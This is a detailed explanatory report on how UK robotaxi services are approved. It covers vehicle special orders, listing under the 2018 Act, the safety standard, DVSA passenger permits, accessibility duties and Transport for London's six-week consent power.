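The government laid another instrument under the Act in the second half of 2026, the period named in the January reports, but it was about advertising. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that the Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026, laid on 7 July, will take effect on 7 January 2027. From then on, businesses marketing a vehicle to its users in the UK may call it "driverless", "self-driving" or "autonomous" only if the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself.

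Companies selling rides may also need to be careful with those words. If passengers count as users for this purpose, a company whose cars are not on the list could have trouble advertising an "autonomous" taxi, even one with a safety driver.

As of 1 November 2026, the government still planned the larger set of regulations for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). DfT has promised to review the permit scheme before full implementation in late 2027. It intends to judge the scheme mainly by how many organisations deploy vehicles and on what scale, so it will have little to assess unless pilots start soon.

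## How is a vehicle approved to drive itself?

A company planning a driverless taxi service has to convince officials that its car can drive safely before it can get a passenger permit. The Department for Transport explained the process in its 31 March 2026 guidance for applicants. The car first needs the same approval and registration as any other car, and then a vehicle special order and a place on the transport secretary's list of self-driving vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency does most of the assessment, but the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency looks at some of the arrangements for running the car.

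### Talks before the application

DfT expects companies to have substantial discussions with the VCA, DVSA and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles before they apply. Companies first answer questions about their commercial plans, the vehicle, the automated driving system (the hardware and software that together do all the driving) and the organisations that will support it.

The formal application then describes the service area, the cars and any modifications to them, the maintenance arrangements and the work staff will do remotely. It must also describe the system's operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions its designers intend it to handle. Every later judgement about safety depends on this description, because a system could be good enough for dry streets in one borough but unfit for a motorway in snow.

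Officials make a preliminary assessment before they accept the application, and they may ask the company to demonstrate the car's driving. This lets them turn away a company whose system is not ready, saving both sides the time of going through the full process.

### Ordinary approval and registration

Like other new cars, a robotaxi normally needs an approval certificate showing that it meets technical standards. A manufacturer can get type approval for a whole model, or a company can put a single car through individual vehicle approval. DfT also mentions multi-stage approval, for vehicles built by more than one company. That would probably suit a production car to which a robotaxi company adds sensors and computers. A company can register a prototype without a certificate, but only for restricted purposes.

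With the certificate, the company can register the car. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency records whether each vehicle can drive itself, and it can record a car as self-driving only after the transport secretary has listed it. A robotaxi therefore starts on the register as an ordinary car, and its registered keeper has to tell the agency when that changes.

### The special order

Special orders under section 44 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 can exempt a vehicle from rules on construction, weight, equipment and use. The VCA issues them on the transport secretary's behalf. An applicant must name each regulation that its car breaks, explain why it cannot reasonably comply, and say what it will do instead to keep the car safe.

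The important exemption for a driverless taxi is from regulation 107, the rule on unattended vehicles. DfT has made almost the whole safety assessment part of the process for granting this exemption. To get it, a company must meet requirements for the vehicle, the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk), its system for managing safety, and the operator.

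Section 44 is an odd legal basis for such a large decision, because Parliament did not write it with robotaxis in mind and the detailed standards, like much of the permit scheme, are only in guidance. But the VCA can attach conditions to an order that give the company some of the duties a driver would otherwise have had.

Each order identifies the individual cars it covers by their registration or vehicle identification numbers. To enlarge its fleet, a company would presumably have to go back to the VCA. DfT can revoke an order if the company breaks a condition. The transport secretary can also refuse to grant one, since DfT does not guarantee any applicant an order.

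### The legal test for listing

A special order lets the car onto the road without formally recognising it as self-driving. Recognition comes from section 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which has a two-part test. The transport secretary must be of the opinion that:

1. the car's design, or a later adaptation, makes it capable of safely driving itself in at least some situations; and
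2. people may lawfully use it on roads or in other public places in Great Britain while it is driving itself, again in at least some situations.

Under the Act, a vehicle is "driving itself" when no individual is controlling it and no individual needs to monitor it. A car still counts as driving itself if control-room staff watch its video feed, as long as its safety does not depend on their watching.

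The second part of the test helps explain why the order comes first, because a car that broke regulation 107 whenever it drove off empty could hardly be lawful to use that way. If the VCA grants an order, officials then recommend the car for listing.

The test does not define "safely" any further, and because it says "at least some", a car that could drive itself only in one small district might pass. Listing therefore does not certify that a car can drive itself anywhere in Britain, and the conditions of the order and the passenger permit have to set the limits. A driverless service still needs listed cars, because DfT will treat a car as "designed or adapted to travel autonomously", the wording of the permit scheme, only if it is on the list.

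### As safe as a competent and careful driver

DfT's guidance sets the level of safety for pilots. The driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

DfT divides the risk into malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, and "insufficiencies". An insufficiency is a weakness in a system that is working as designed, such as software that does not recognise a cyclist carrying a ladder. DfT refers companies to an industry standard for each, but it gives the second as ISO 21488, apparently a misprint for ISO 21448.

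Criminal law also uses the "competent and careful" standard, and driving that falls below it is careless driving. A court applies the standard to one piece of driving after the event, but the VCA has the much harder task of applying it in advance to everything a system might do.

The standard is higher than the average driver's, but nobody has established how much higher. The government's consultation on safety principles points out that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Participants in six public workshops commissioned by DfT moderately supported the standard and were more accepting once they understood that it was above average, but they often found its wording ambiguous. According to the government's summary of responses to its 2025 call for evidence, several respondents argued that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human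 drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft.

Serious collisions are too rare for a small pilot to show that a car meets the standard by counting them. Suppose, using invented figures, that competent and careful drivers had one every ten million miles and that a fleet of a hundred cars each drove 50,000 miles a year. The fleet would have to cover about 30 million miles without a serious collision before its operator could be 95% confident that its rate was lower, which would take six years. A company also cannot collect this evidence in Britain before it has permission to start.

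For similar reasons, DfT decided against a numerical target in its permanent rules. It expects early deployments to be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It also admits that problems with data collection in some police forces make local comparisons unreliable.

A company could offer crash records from abroad instead. DfT's consultation paper cites Waymo's American results as encouraging, but the London Assembly's transport committee was unconvinced that such results would apply to London's complicated roads.

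The alternative is to judge how the car behaves. The DVSA, which runs driving tests for people, has worked with the VCA to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The two agencies intend to use it first on applications for special orders, so a robotaxi will in effect take a driving test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners.

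In May 2026 Britain also proposed that manufacturers should be free to choose how they work out and apply the standard, and should explain their method, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a record of UN discussions. A manufacturer could judge its system against a list of behaviours or compare it with a "reference driver", a model of how a good driver would respond to the same situation.

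Behaviour is the more practical basis for approving a pilot, but a driving test is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. An examiner can assume that a learner who drives well for half an hour in traffic also knows what a child is and why children run into roads. Software that has handled a thousand junctions well may still fail at one that any human would find easy. The VCA therefore needs to know how a company built and tested its system, as well as how the car drives during the test.

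### The draft safety principles

The Department for Transport (DfT) is preparing a more formal version of the standard for the permanent system, in the statement of safety principles that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires. According to DfT's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) will authorise vehicles, which will still need type approval.

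The Act gives the statement two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act would allow a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the June 2026 draft sets it at "equivalent" to that level. DfT argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. It also worries that stricter rules than other countries have would delay the vehicles and any safety benefits they bring.

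Some respondents to the call for evidence thought this unambitious. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. "Careful and competent" is not easy to measure either, which weakens DfT's point about measurement. Its concern about delay is more persuasive, provided the vehicles are safer than the drivers they would replace.

The draft has ten principles. Seven describe good driving of any kind: obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the road and weather, behaving predictably, and dealing safely with other road users and with emergency services. Under the other three, a self-driving vehicle should:

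- improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
- drive itself only within the limits of its design; and
- suit the territory where it will operate.

DfT says that comparisons with human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This could make foreign crash records harder to use, because a comparison with all drivers in Phoenix or San Francisco would meet neither condition.

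| | Pilots now | The permanent system |
|---|---|---|
| Legal recognition | Special order and listing | Authorisation under the 2024 Act |
| Safety level | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Equivalent to careful and competent human drivers, in the June 2026 draft |
| Where the standard appears | Non-statutory guidance | A statement required by the Act |
| Effect on road safety overall | No separate test in the guidance | Roads should be safer than without the vehicles |

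The consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The transport technology association ITS UK called the draft a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response by early December, so the statement is still a draft. Pilots do not depend on the statement, but companies have good reason to prepare for it now because DfT expects to use the same behavioural framework when it authorises vehicles.

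### The three parts of the driving assessment

According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the assessment for a special order covers the driving system's capability, cyber security and software updates, and how the operation is managed. The driving system is examined in three parts.

The VCA starts by auditing the company's processes. It examines the safety management system, which sets out how the company finds and controls risks, and checks whether staff follow it in practice. It also checks whether the company's simulations are credible enough to use as evidence. If a simulated car stops more quickly on a wet road than the real one does, the VCA has reason to doubt every result that depends on its braking.

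The VCA then reviews the safety case. A company might claim that its car gives way to pedestrians at zebra crossings, and support the claim with results from many versions of that scenario. Assessors decide whether the results justify the claim, and whether all the claims together cover the conditions in which the car will work. The case must also show that the system is safe for the people using it, records data about its performance and can withstand electromagnetic interference.

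Finally, the VCA checks the company's evidence by running its own spot tests on real roads, on a track and in simulation. On a track, testers can send a dummy child into the car's path, and in simulation they can repeat the scene with hundreds of small changes. Only real roads have the mix of buses, cyclists, delivery vans and pedestrians that the car will meet in service. If a listed method does not suit a system, the company can propose another and explain why it is equivalent.

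Some respondents to the call for evidence objected that this approach relies too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases. They compared it unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and the regulation of medicines. The comparison with medicines only partly supports their objection, since drug companies also run most of their own trials and submit the results to a regulator. But medicines regulators have decades of experience in judging those results and fairly settled ideas of what a good trial looks like. The VCA has neither for driverless taxis. DfT's guidance does not specify a number of tests or a pass mark, so a lot depends on how skilled the assessors are and how willing they are to refuse a company that ministers would like to see succeed.

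### Cyber security and software updates

An attacker who broke into a robotaxi company's systems might be able to affect every car in the fleet. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) therefore assesses cyber security alongside the driving system, using UN Regulation 155 on cyber security and UN Regulation 156 on software updates. The VCA already offers manufacturers audits for both approvals, according to its *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, so it has some experience with them.

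The operator also needs to protect its own computers. It must assess itself against a National Cyber Security Centre framework and supply evidence for its answers. Officials may also ask for a diagram of how information passes between the cars and remote staff. DfT expects more detailed evidence from operators with larger fleets or more control over their vehicles.

A software update can change how a car drives after the VCA has assessed it. DfT therefore requires a company to notify the VCA before making certain changes to hardware or software, which the conditions of the order will specify. The VCA may accept periodic notice of lesser changes.

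DfT has understandably left the dividing line to be settled case by case, but it will be difficult to draw for systems that learn from data, because retraining one to handle roundabouts better could also change what it does at a pedestrian crossing. DfT also asks only for notification. The VCA could presumably use a condition to make a company wait for its agreement, and it probably should for a major update.

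### The audit of the operator

Even a good driving system needs a competent operator. Assessors examine the operator's safety policy and internal checks, and how it manages operational risks and monitors performance. They review its documents first, then visit the site before the service starts to see whether staff follow them.

The operator has to show that it can detect and respond to a fault during a journey, maintain the cars and check them before they go out. It also needs insurance for the vehicles and the operation, and a plan for incidents that tells emergency crews, among other things, how to get into a car and stop it moving.

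DVSA considers the operator's staff and premises. An operator should assess the risks of each job in its control rooms, depots and customer support centres, including the risk that an employee might misuse access to the cars. It also has to provide evidence on training, tiredness, background checks and where staff work, including any policy on working from home. Where health matters to a role, DfT wants a UK-registered doctor to assess the employee's fitness. These checks on staff, whom passengers may never see, resemble those for minicab drivers.

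### Why remote staff may only advise

DfT allows remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise the driving system. If a lorry blocks a street, for example, an employee might look at the camera images and suggest going round it. The driving system would still have to decide whether the gap was safe, and do the steering and braking.

By definition, a vehicle is not "driving itself" if an employee has to control or monitor it. The transport secretary therefore cannot list the vehicle based on that driving, and the company is running a trial with a remote safety driver.

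Relying on a remote human to brake is also dangerous in practice, because mobile signals are sometimes slow or lost. A car that loses contact with a remote adviser should at worst get stuck, but the company must still provide evidence about the delay, capacity and coverage of its connection, and about what the car will do if the connection fails.

The boundary between advice and control is less clear in practice than in the rule. DfT's list of risks that an operator should consider for each job includes staff who can "exert control over vehicle functions", override safety systems or give tactical advice about the car's path. Some of those powers might have nothing to do with driving, but an employee who draws a path for the car to follow has considerable influence over it, whatever their job title. Assessors will need to give the driving system deliberately bad suggestions to test whether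 it can reject them.

### The UN regulation behind the guidance

DfT based much of the assessment on a UN regulation that was still a draft when it published the guidance. The guidance refers to the regulation's March 2026 text on topics including the driving task, the safety case, data recording and virtual testing. Common rules should let a manufacturer reuse much of its evidence in other countries, which DfT hopes will reduce costs and bring in new safety technology sooner.

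The VCA's assessment has few fixed tests because of how the regulation was drafted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafters relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail criteria. The regulation covers systems that do all the driving, not those that only assist a driver, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

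The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Draft Regulation No. 185 in late June 2026, but it is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries that belong to the underlying treaty. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. Britain supports it, and that many objections seem unlikely. The earliest likely date is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected wait as roughly one month, which was far too short.

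This need not delay any pilots, because DfT uses the regulation to inform its assessment and does not require formal approval under it. The changes to the text are more of a problem. The March draft still had unsettled passages, and the final version has different requirements for data recording and for fallback, which is how the system responds when it cannot continue driving normally (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A company that began preparing its evidence in the spring should check which version the VCA wants to use.

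In preparation for a meeting in September, UN experts were also still working on a guide to interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulation as a beginning, but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating it as "definitive validation of this technology".

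### Cars without a steering wheel

DfT expects that vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls are "unlikely to be approvable" for now. Officials have not yet adapted the ordinary vehicle approval rules to such designs. This approval comes before any assessment of how well the car drives itself, so a manufacturer with an excellent driving system could still be unable to get the certificate it needs to register the car.

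This should not affect the best-known London plans. Waymo's electric Jaguar is a converted production car with the usual controls. Uber and Wayve's cars also have a driver's seat and, for now, a driver. Baidu would have a problem if it wanted to bring over a model without a steering wheel. The rule would also exclude a vehicle like the one built by Amazon's Zoox, which has no driver's seat, but Zoox is not among the three groups planning to run cars in London.

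The restriction may not last long. In June the UN forum also adopted changes to roughly 90 existing regulations to suit automated vehicles, including those without driver controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists some unfinished work, including crash protection for one new category of vehicle and lamps to show that a car is driving itself. Even when that work is complete, DfT may have to change its own approval routes before a car with no steering wheel can carry passengers in London.

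## How does an operator get a permit to carry passengers?

The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) decides whether a car can drive itself. The automated passenger services (APS) permit covers the rest of the service, such as how people book, what happens if they feel threatened on the way, and who helps them if the car breaks down. A company with a safe car could still be refused a permit because it had no plan for passengers who can't get out without help.

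Minicab drivers deal with most of these problems without a written plan, but a company without drivers has to anticipate them and convince the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) that its plans would work.

### What an applicant must show

The guidance for applicants from the Department for Transport (DfT) sets four general requirements.

The company must be of good repute. DVSA may consider its experience of running passenger services in Britain or elsewhere, any criminal convictions, and whether a regulator has ever changed, suspended or withdrawn one of its licences. Officials could therefore consider how a robotaxi company had behaved in American or Chinese cities.

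The applicant must also have enough money before the service starts and keep enough for as long as the permit lasts. DfT does not name a sum. The evidence can be full accounts, a certified bank statement or a financial guarantee, and it should be in the applicant's own name. A British subsidiary could not just cite its parent's wealth, although a guarantee from the parent might be enough.

The other two requirements are operational competence, shown in an operational plan, and safety assurance, shown in a deployment safety plan. These plans are the longest parts of an application. DVSA's online form, *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, has twelve headings in all, including data management and any talks with local groups.

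The form is only for services without a safety driver, so a company that wants a permit for a trial with a safety driver would need to ask DVSA how to apply.

In its response to the 2025 consultation, the Department for Transport said it had described what it expects from a service without setting formal minimum standards. It said it may consider such standards as the market matures. This approach suits pilots that may differ a lot, but the guidance does not specify how quickly applicants' staff must answer a panic button.

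### The operational plan

The operational plan describes where the service will run, which cars it will use, how the company will train staff and handle complaints, and what the company will do if the service cannot operate. It must include proof of insurance for carrying passengers. The company also has to say where it will maintain and park the cars, and provide any relevant planning permission. In inner London, finding a depot with enough space and chargers could be a serious obstacle.

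DfT also wants applicants to show that they can improve local transport and fit in with existing services. That should be easier in a town with few evening buses than in central London, where a robotaxi would compete with the Underground, buses, black cabs and thousands of minicabs. A London applicant might do better by focusing on a specific gap, such as late-night journeys to hospitals.

If other firms provide part of the service, the applicant must describe the contracts and how it will monitor them. The permit holder remains responsible for the whole service, even if another company takes the bookings, cleans the cars or answers calls. In a partnership such as Wayve and Uber's, whichever company held the permit would be responsible for the other's part in the service. A significant change in the contracts might also require a change to the permit.

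### Stranded passengers, strangers and children

The deployment safety plan must cover remote or in-person help for passengers, emergency instructions, disruptive people, and what happens to passengers if the automated service fails.

DfT expects an operator's incident plan to include a way for passengers to reach their destination safely if their car cannot continue. A passenger stranded at two in the morning needs to know whether to stay inside, how to reach a person, and how they will get home. A replacement car would be enough for one passenger, but a fault in shared software could stop the whole fleet. If that happened while 30 cars were carrying passengers and five people were answering calls, each would have six groups of passengers to help. DfT does not set a staffing ratio, so DVSA will have to judge whether a company's arrangements are adequate.

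Respondents to the consultation worried about strangers getting into a car that someone else had booked, or attacking it with the passenger inside. DfT suggests safeguards including video recording, panic buttons and remote monitoring. It has not prescribed how pilot cars should be marked, because it hopes to learn from different approaches. The company will still need to make sure passengers can find the right car and that its doors open only for them.

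DfT's list of possible safeguards includes "limitations and safeguarding for children carried as passengers", but it sets no minimum age for travelling alone. Respondents wanted each company to publish a clear policy. They also asked about child seats and what staff would do if a child were left in the car.

A company could restrict the service to adults, but an adult could still book a ride and put a child in the car alone. Staff would need a way to notice this and end the journey safely, since leaving a ten-year-old on the pavement would be worse than completing the trip. If the company allowed children to travel alone, it would need to decide who could collect them and what to do if nobody came.

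A professional body told DfT that taxi drivers often help to identify victims of exploitation, and a local authority noted that many areas train drivers to recognise the signs. Criminals might prefer a car with no driver to notice a frightened teenager travelling with an adult. An emergency service representative suggested sending live video to a control room to address this risk. DfT requires cameras or another form of monitoring in the passenger compartment, but does not require anyone to watch all the time.

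More monitoring also means less privacy. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, considers the use of personal data in automated vehicles high-risk, and DfT strongly advises companies to assess how this use affects people's privacy. A company could limit live video to times when a passenger called for help or software detected something unusual, but it would then depend on the software to detect a passenger too frightened to call.

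DfT thinks basic criminal record checks are reasonable at first for remote assistants and customer service staff, who never meet passengers. Taxi and minicab drivers have enhanced checks. Some respondents thought these would be excessive for remote staff, and DfT pointed out that companies would usually record their conversations with passengers. That is a fair argument about physical danger, but a remote employee might still know where a passenger lives and be able to talk to her while she is alone in the car. DfT is considering whether to make these staff eligible for enhanced checks.

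### Older and disabled passengers

Section 87 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires officials deciding on a permit to consider whether, and how far, granting it is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide automated passenger services for older or disabled people.

This duty concerns what officials can learn, but does not by itself require the service to be accessible. A company with ordinary cars could argue that officials would learn how well blind passengers can use its app, though they would learn more from a company whose cars have wheelchair ramps. The duty should also favour variety, because officials would probably learn much less from a fifth pilot using the same model of car than from the first.

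In March 2024, Simon Lightwood, then a shadow transport minister, proposed that a service should get a permit only if it met official standards for giving passengers information in an accessible format, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 82* (2024). Parliament left this requirement out of the Act, and the permit regulations that Lightwood laid as a minister two years later did not include it either.

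In June 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government thought detailed rules would be counterproductive for new kinds of service, and that DVSA could enforce permit conditions on accessibility (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Brinton objected that companies were already specifying and manufacturing the vehicles while the government was still consulting. Her objection was a good one, because a company can't easily add a ramp to a finished car, however quickly officials revise the guidance.

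For now, each applicant writes an accessibility plan. It should explain how disabled people can book, contact staff and get in and out of the car, including in an emergency, and how the service will accommodate assistance dogs. The company must also record and investigate any problems that disabled passengers report with these arrangements.

DfT's guidance does not require any car to take a passenger in a wheelchair. Even with a suitable car, a passenger may need help getting from the front door to the kerb or fastening a wheelchair in place. Some companies are considering optional assistants who would travel in the car. This might be best for some passengers, but it would bring back much of the labour cost the companies hoped to save.

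The Department for Transport (DfT) planned for an accessibility advisory panel to start meeting in spring 2026. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles lists ten members, including transport researchers, members of the government's existing committee on disabled people's transport, and an NHS specialist who helps people return to driving. Meetings last about two hours and should take place every six to eight weeks. DfT's *Role Profile* (2025) offered members £150 per half-day for an 18-month term.

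The panel advises on guidance, good practice and what permit holders should report. It has no formal role in granting permits, and DVSA does not have to follow its advice. Applications opened in May 2026, so the first applicants probably had to design their services before the panel could have much influence. The panel may have more influence on the second round of pilots, especially if companies publish honest accounts of which passengers they could not serve.

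### How DVSA assesses an application

According to *Interacting with self driving vehicles first responders*, the government's guidance for emergency services, a specialist DVSA team reviews the applicant's operational, safety and incident plans, then visits the company to assess its operations. An assessor could, for example, ask staff to deal with a simulated call from a passenger trapped in a car.

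DVSA also inspects the cars before the service starts, to make sure they meet any permit conditions. This inspection has a different purpose from the VCA's tests, so a car that handles every junction correctly could still fail it if passengers have no way to call for help.

By law, DVSA must consult any traffic authorities and emergency services that it thinks the service is likely to affect substantially. In London, the traffic authorities include Transport for London (TfL) for the main roads and the boroughs for most others. DfT also wants DVSA to consult police forces consistently, so that officials can assess the implications for policing nationally before they grant any permit.

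Traffic authorities mainly wanted to know where cars would stop for passengers, where they would wait between journeys, and how they would receive information about road closures. Emergency services asked how the cars would react to blue lights and temporary barriers, how crews could stop or move them, and whether a car that lost its mobile signal might block the road to a major incident.

One emergency service representative pointed to cases abroad in which automated vehicles had obstructed fire stations, and wanted applicants to be required to meet the emergency services and produce formal risk assessments and written plans to reduce the risks. DfT strongly encourages early meetings but does not require them. A company that avoids them is taking a risk, because DVSA must consult the affected services. If a fire brigade raises a problem that the company has not dealt with, DVSA can delay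 the permit, add conditions or refuse it, though the brigade itself cannot veto it.

DVSA can do much of this work while the VCA assesses the car. If the permit applicant is also the operator, it does not have to submit the same evidence separately to each agency. DVSA cannot grant a permit for a driverless service until the transport secretary has listed the car as self-driving. Working in parallel could save months, but the company might pay to prepare a full permit application for a car that the VCA then rejects.

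### Short permits and no fee

Pilot permits are limited to 12 to 18 months, so officials have to reassess each service fairly soon, but the timing may be awkward for companies. If DVSA granted an 18-month permit in March 2027, it would last until September 2028, well after the government expects the rest of the Act to take effect. The company would probably have to move its cars and operation to the new system partway through the pilot.

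There is no fee for a permit yet. One respondent wanted a fee to discourage frivolous applications, but the work involved should already discourage them. The company still has to pay for its staff, insurance, depot and control room long before it collects any fares.

### An example with 50 cars in inner London

For example, a company might want to run 50 driverless cars in Camden, Islington and Hackney, which customers would book in an app. The cars would be an existing electric model with a steering wheel and added sensors, and the company would hold the permit and run the service itself.

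The Vehicle Certification Agency expects an operator to begin by talking to it, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The operator should approach Transport for London (TfL), the three boroughs and the emergency services at about the same time. TfL licenses taxis and private hire vehicles throughout London, so its consent is the only local consent the operator needs. The boroughs can give their views as traffic authorities, but they cannot block the permit.

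The company then needs the following approvals. Some of the work can overlap.

| Step | Who is in charge | What it depends on | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | VCA | Evidence that the company and its driving system are ready, perhaps with a demonstration | The VCA does not accept the formal application |
| Vehicle approval and registration | VCA for type approval; the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency for registration | The ordinary technical standards for cars | The modified car does not get a certificate |
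| Vehicle special order | VCA, for the transport secretary | The driving system, safety case, safety management and operator, including DVSA's checks on staff and premises | The VCA finds a weakness, or the transport secretary decides against an order |
| Listing | Transport secretary | Whether the car can safely and lawfully drive itself | The transport secretary is not satisfied |
| Permit assessment | DVSA | The application documents and the site visit | Missing documents cause delay; poor plans can lead to refusal |
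| Consultation | DVSA | The views of affected traffic authorities and emergency services | A serious problem remains unresolved |
| Local consent | TfL | TfL's own view of the service | TfL refuses and gives written reasons |
| Final decision on the permit | DVSA, for the transport secretary | Listed cars, TfL's consent, the inspection and any outstanding matters | DVSA is still not satisfied |

Suppose the VCA is happy with the driving, but the London Fire Brigade tells DVSA that its crews would not know how to move a car blocking a station. The company could provide instructions and training, and DVSA could make these a permit condition. The problem should be fairly easy to solve, but the company would have saved time by asking the brigade first.

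A disagreement with TfL could be more serious. Once DVSA is content for the application to proceed, it formally asks TfL for consent, and TfL has six weeks to say yes or no. TfL cannot approve 30 cars if it thinks 50 are too many, so the company has to agree on the number beforehand or risk losing the whole application. If TfL refused, the special order and the listing could presumably remain in force, so the company's cars could legally drive themselves around London but could not carry passengers under a permit.

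The length of the approval process is hard to predict. The only fixed period is TfL's six weeks, and DfT says that timescales are likely to vary significantly from case to case. Any launch date announced before the VCA has accepted the company's application is therefore mostly a guess.

If the operator gets every approval, DVSA issues the permit and customers can start booking rides. To add more cars later, the operator will need TfL's consent again and a special order that covers the new cars.

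## What say does London have?

Transport for London (TfL) can stop a driverless taxi service from starting but has little control over one already running. Under section 85 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service without the consent of every licensing authority in whose area the cars may operate. In London that authority is TfL. The Mayor and the London Assembly's transport committee both want TfL to have more power. The Department for Transport (DfT) said in June 2026 that it had no plans to change the arrangement.

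### Six weeks to say yes or no

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) asks TfL for consent in writing. TfL has six weeks to answer, including the day of the request. If it misses the deadline, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

If DVSA sent its request on Monday 1 March 2027, the six weeks would end on Sunday 11 April. There are four possible outcomes.

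| What TfL does by 11 April | Legal effect | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Consents | DVSA may grant the permit | DVSA finishes its assessment, and can still refuse |
| Refuses, with written reasons | DVSA cannot grant the permit | The application ends |
| Refuses, without written reasons | TfL counts as having consented | DVSA may grant the permit against TfL's wishes |
| Does not reply | TfL counts as having consented | DVSA may grant the permit once the six weeks are over |

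If TfL sent a refusal without reasons in the third week, it could probably make the refusal valid by sending the reasons before the deadline. The Act does not specify how detailed they must be. A single paragraph about congestion might be enough to prevent automatic consent, although a court could still decide that it was a poor basis for the decision.

TfL can only answer on the application as it stands, so a conditional yes might cause more trouble than a refusal. If TfL agreed to the service on condition that the company halved its fleet, DVSA might conclude that TfL had neither given nor refused consent. After six weeks, TfL would then be treated as having consented to the whole fleet. It would be safer for TfL to refuse, give the size of the fleet as its reason, and invite the company to apply again.

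The company has no specific right of appeal against a refusal. DfT suggests in *Automated passenger service permits* that the company could use the authority's own complaints procedures, and it could presumably ask the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful. But the transport secretary cannot overrule TfL. In this respect TfL has more power over robotaxis than a borough has over new buildings, because a developer refused planning permission can appeal to the government.

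Six weeks is a short time for TfL to consider a new kind of transport service, but its talks with companies beforehand have no time limit. DfT wants companies to approach TfL early, and TfL can use those talks to say what it would refuse. TfL probably has most of its influence at this stage, because companies can still change their plans. However, the talks are voluntary, and TfL cannot pause the six-week period once DVSA has sent its request.

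### Journeys across the boundary

Each authority must consent for its own area, so a service between London and Gatwick Airport would need consent from both TfL and Crawley's council. DfT does not expect any pilot to cross a boundary like this.

The rule also closes a gap that has annoyed TfL for years. Minicab drivers and cars licensed by other councils can work in London even if they don't meet London's standards. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, worried that driverless cars would have the same problem. TaxiPoint's *Who should control London's robocabs?* quotes him as wanting any reform of cross-border hiring to apply to them too. Section 85 already does much of what he wants for services with a permit, because a company cannot get consent from a more lenient council and then send its cars to London. A service that has a licensed driver on board and runs under ordinary private hire law could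 presumably still exploit the gap.

### What TfL may take into account

The Act gives no criteria for consent, and DfT accepts that authorities have considerable discretion. It suggests that they might consider:

- whether the service supports local transport plans, environmental strategies, and taxi and private hire policy;
- which local organisations the company has consulted, and whether it changed its plans as a result;
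- where the cars will go, where they will stop for passengers, and what they will do between journeys, including driving around empty;
- the number of cars, their make and model, and what fuel they use; and
- the days and hours of service, how it fits in with public transport, and how accessible it is.

DfT also says a consenting authority does not need to assess any modifications to a car or whether it can drive itself safely and legally. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) and DVSA do that.

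This does not forbid TfL from considering safety, and TfL would find the subject hard to avoid because the Mayor's Transport Strategy includes Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries from collisions on London's streets by 2041. TfL could reasonably refuse a plan in which cars would keep stopping across a busy cycle lane. A refusal would be harder to justify if it were based on TfL's own engineers disagreeing with the VCA about how well the software brakes.

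### TfL's policy so far

TfL's policy on self-driving vehicles is short and general. TfL (2025) wants any such service to help deliver the Mayor's Transport Strategy and to support five outcomes:

- a safer road network, where people feel able to walk, cycle and use public transport;
- a more efficient and reliable one, which gives priority to those ways of travelling and supports efficient deliveries;
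- better access to travel, and shorter journeys, for people with accessibility needs;
- cleaner air and lower carbon emissions; and
- security against crime and terrorism, including protection for vulnerable people and for privacy.

This list is too vague to predict whether TfL would approve 50 cars in Camden. It sets no thresholds, and TfL does not say what it would do about a service that helped disabled passengers but added to traffic. TfL admits that it could take many years to build up reliable evidence about the vehicles.

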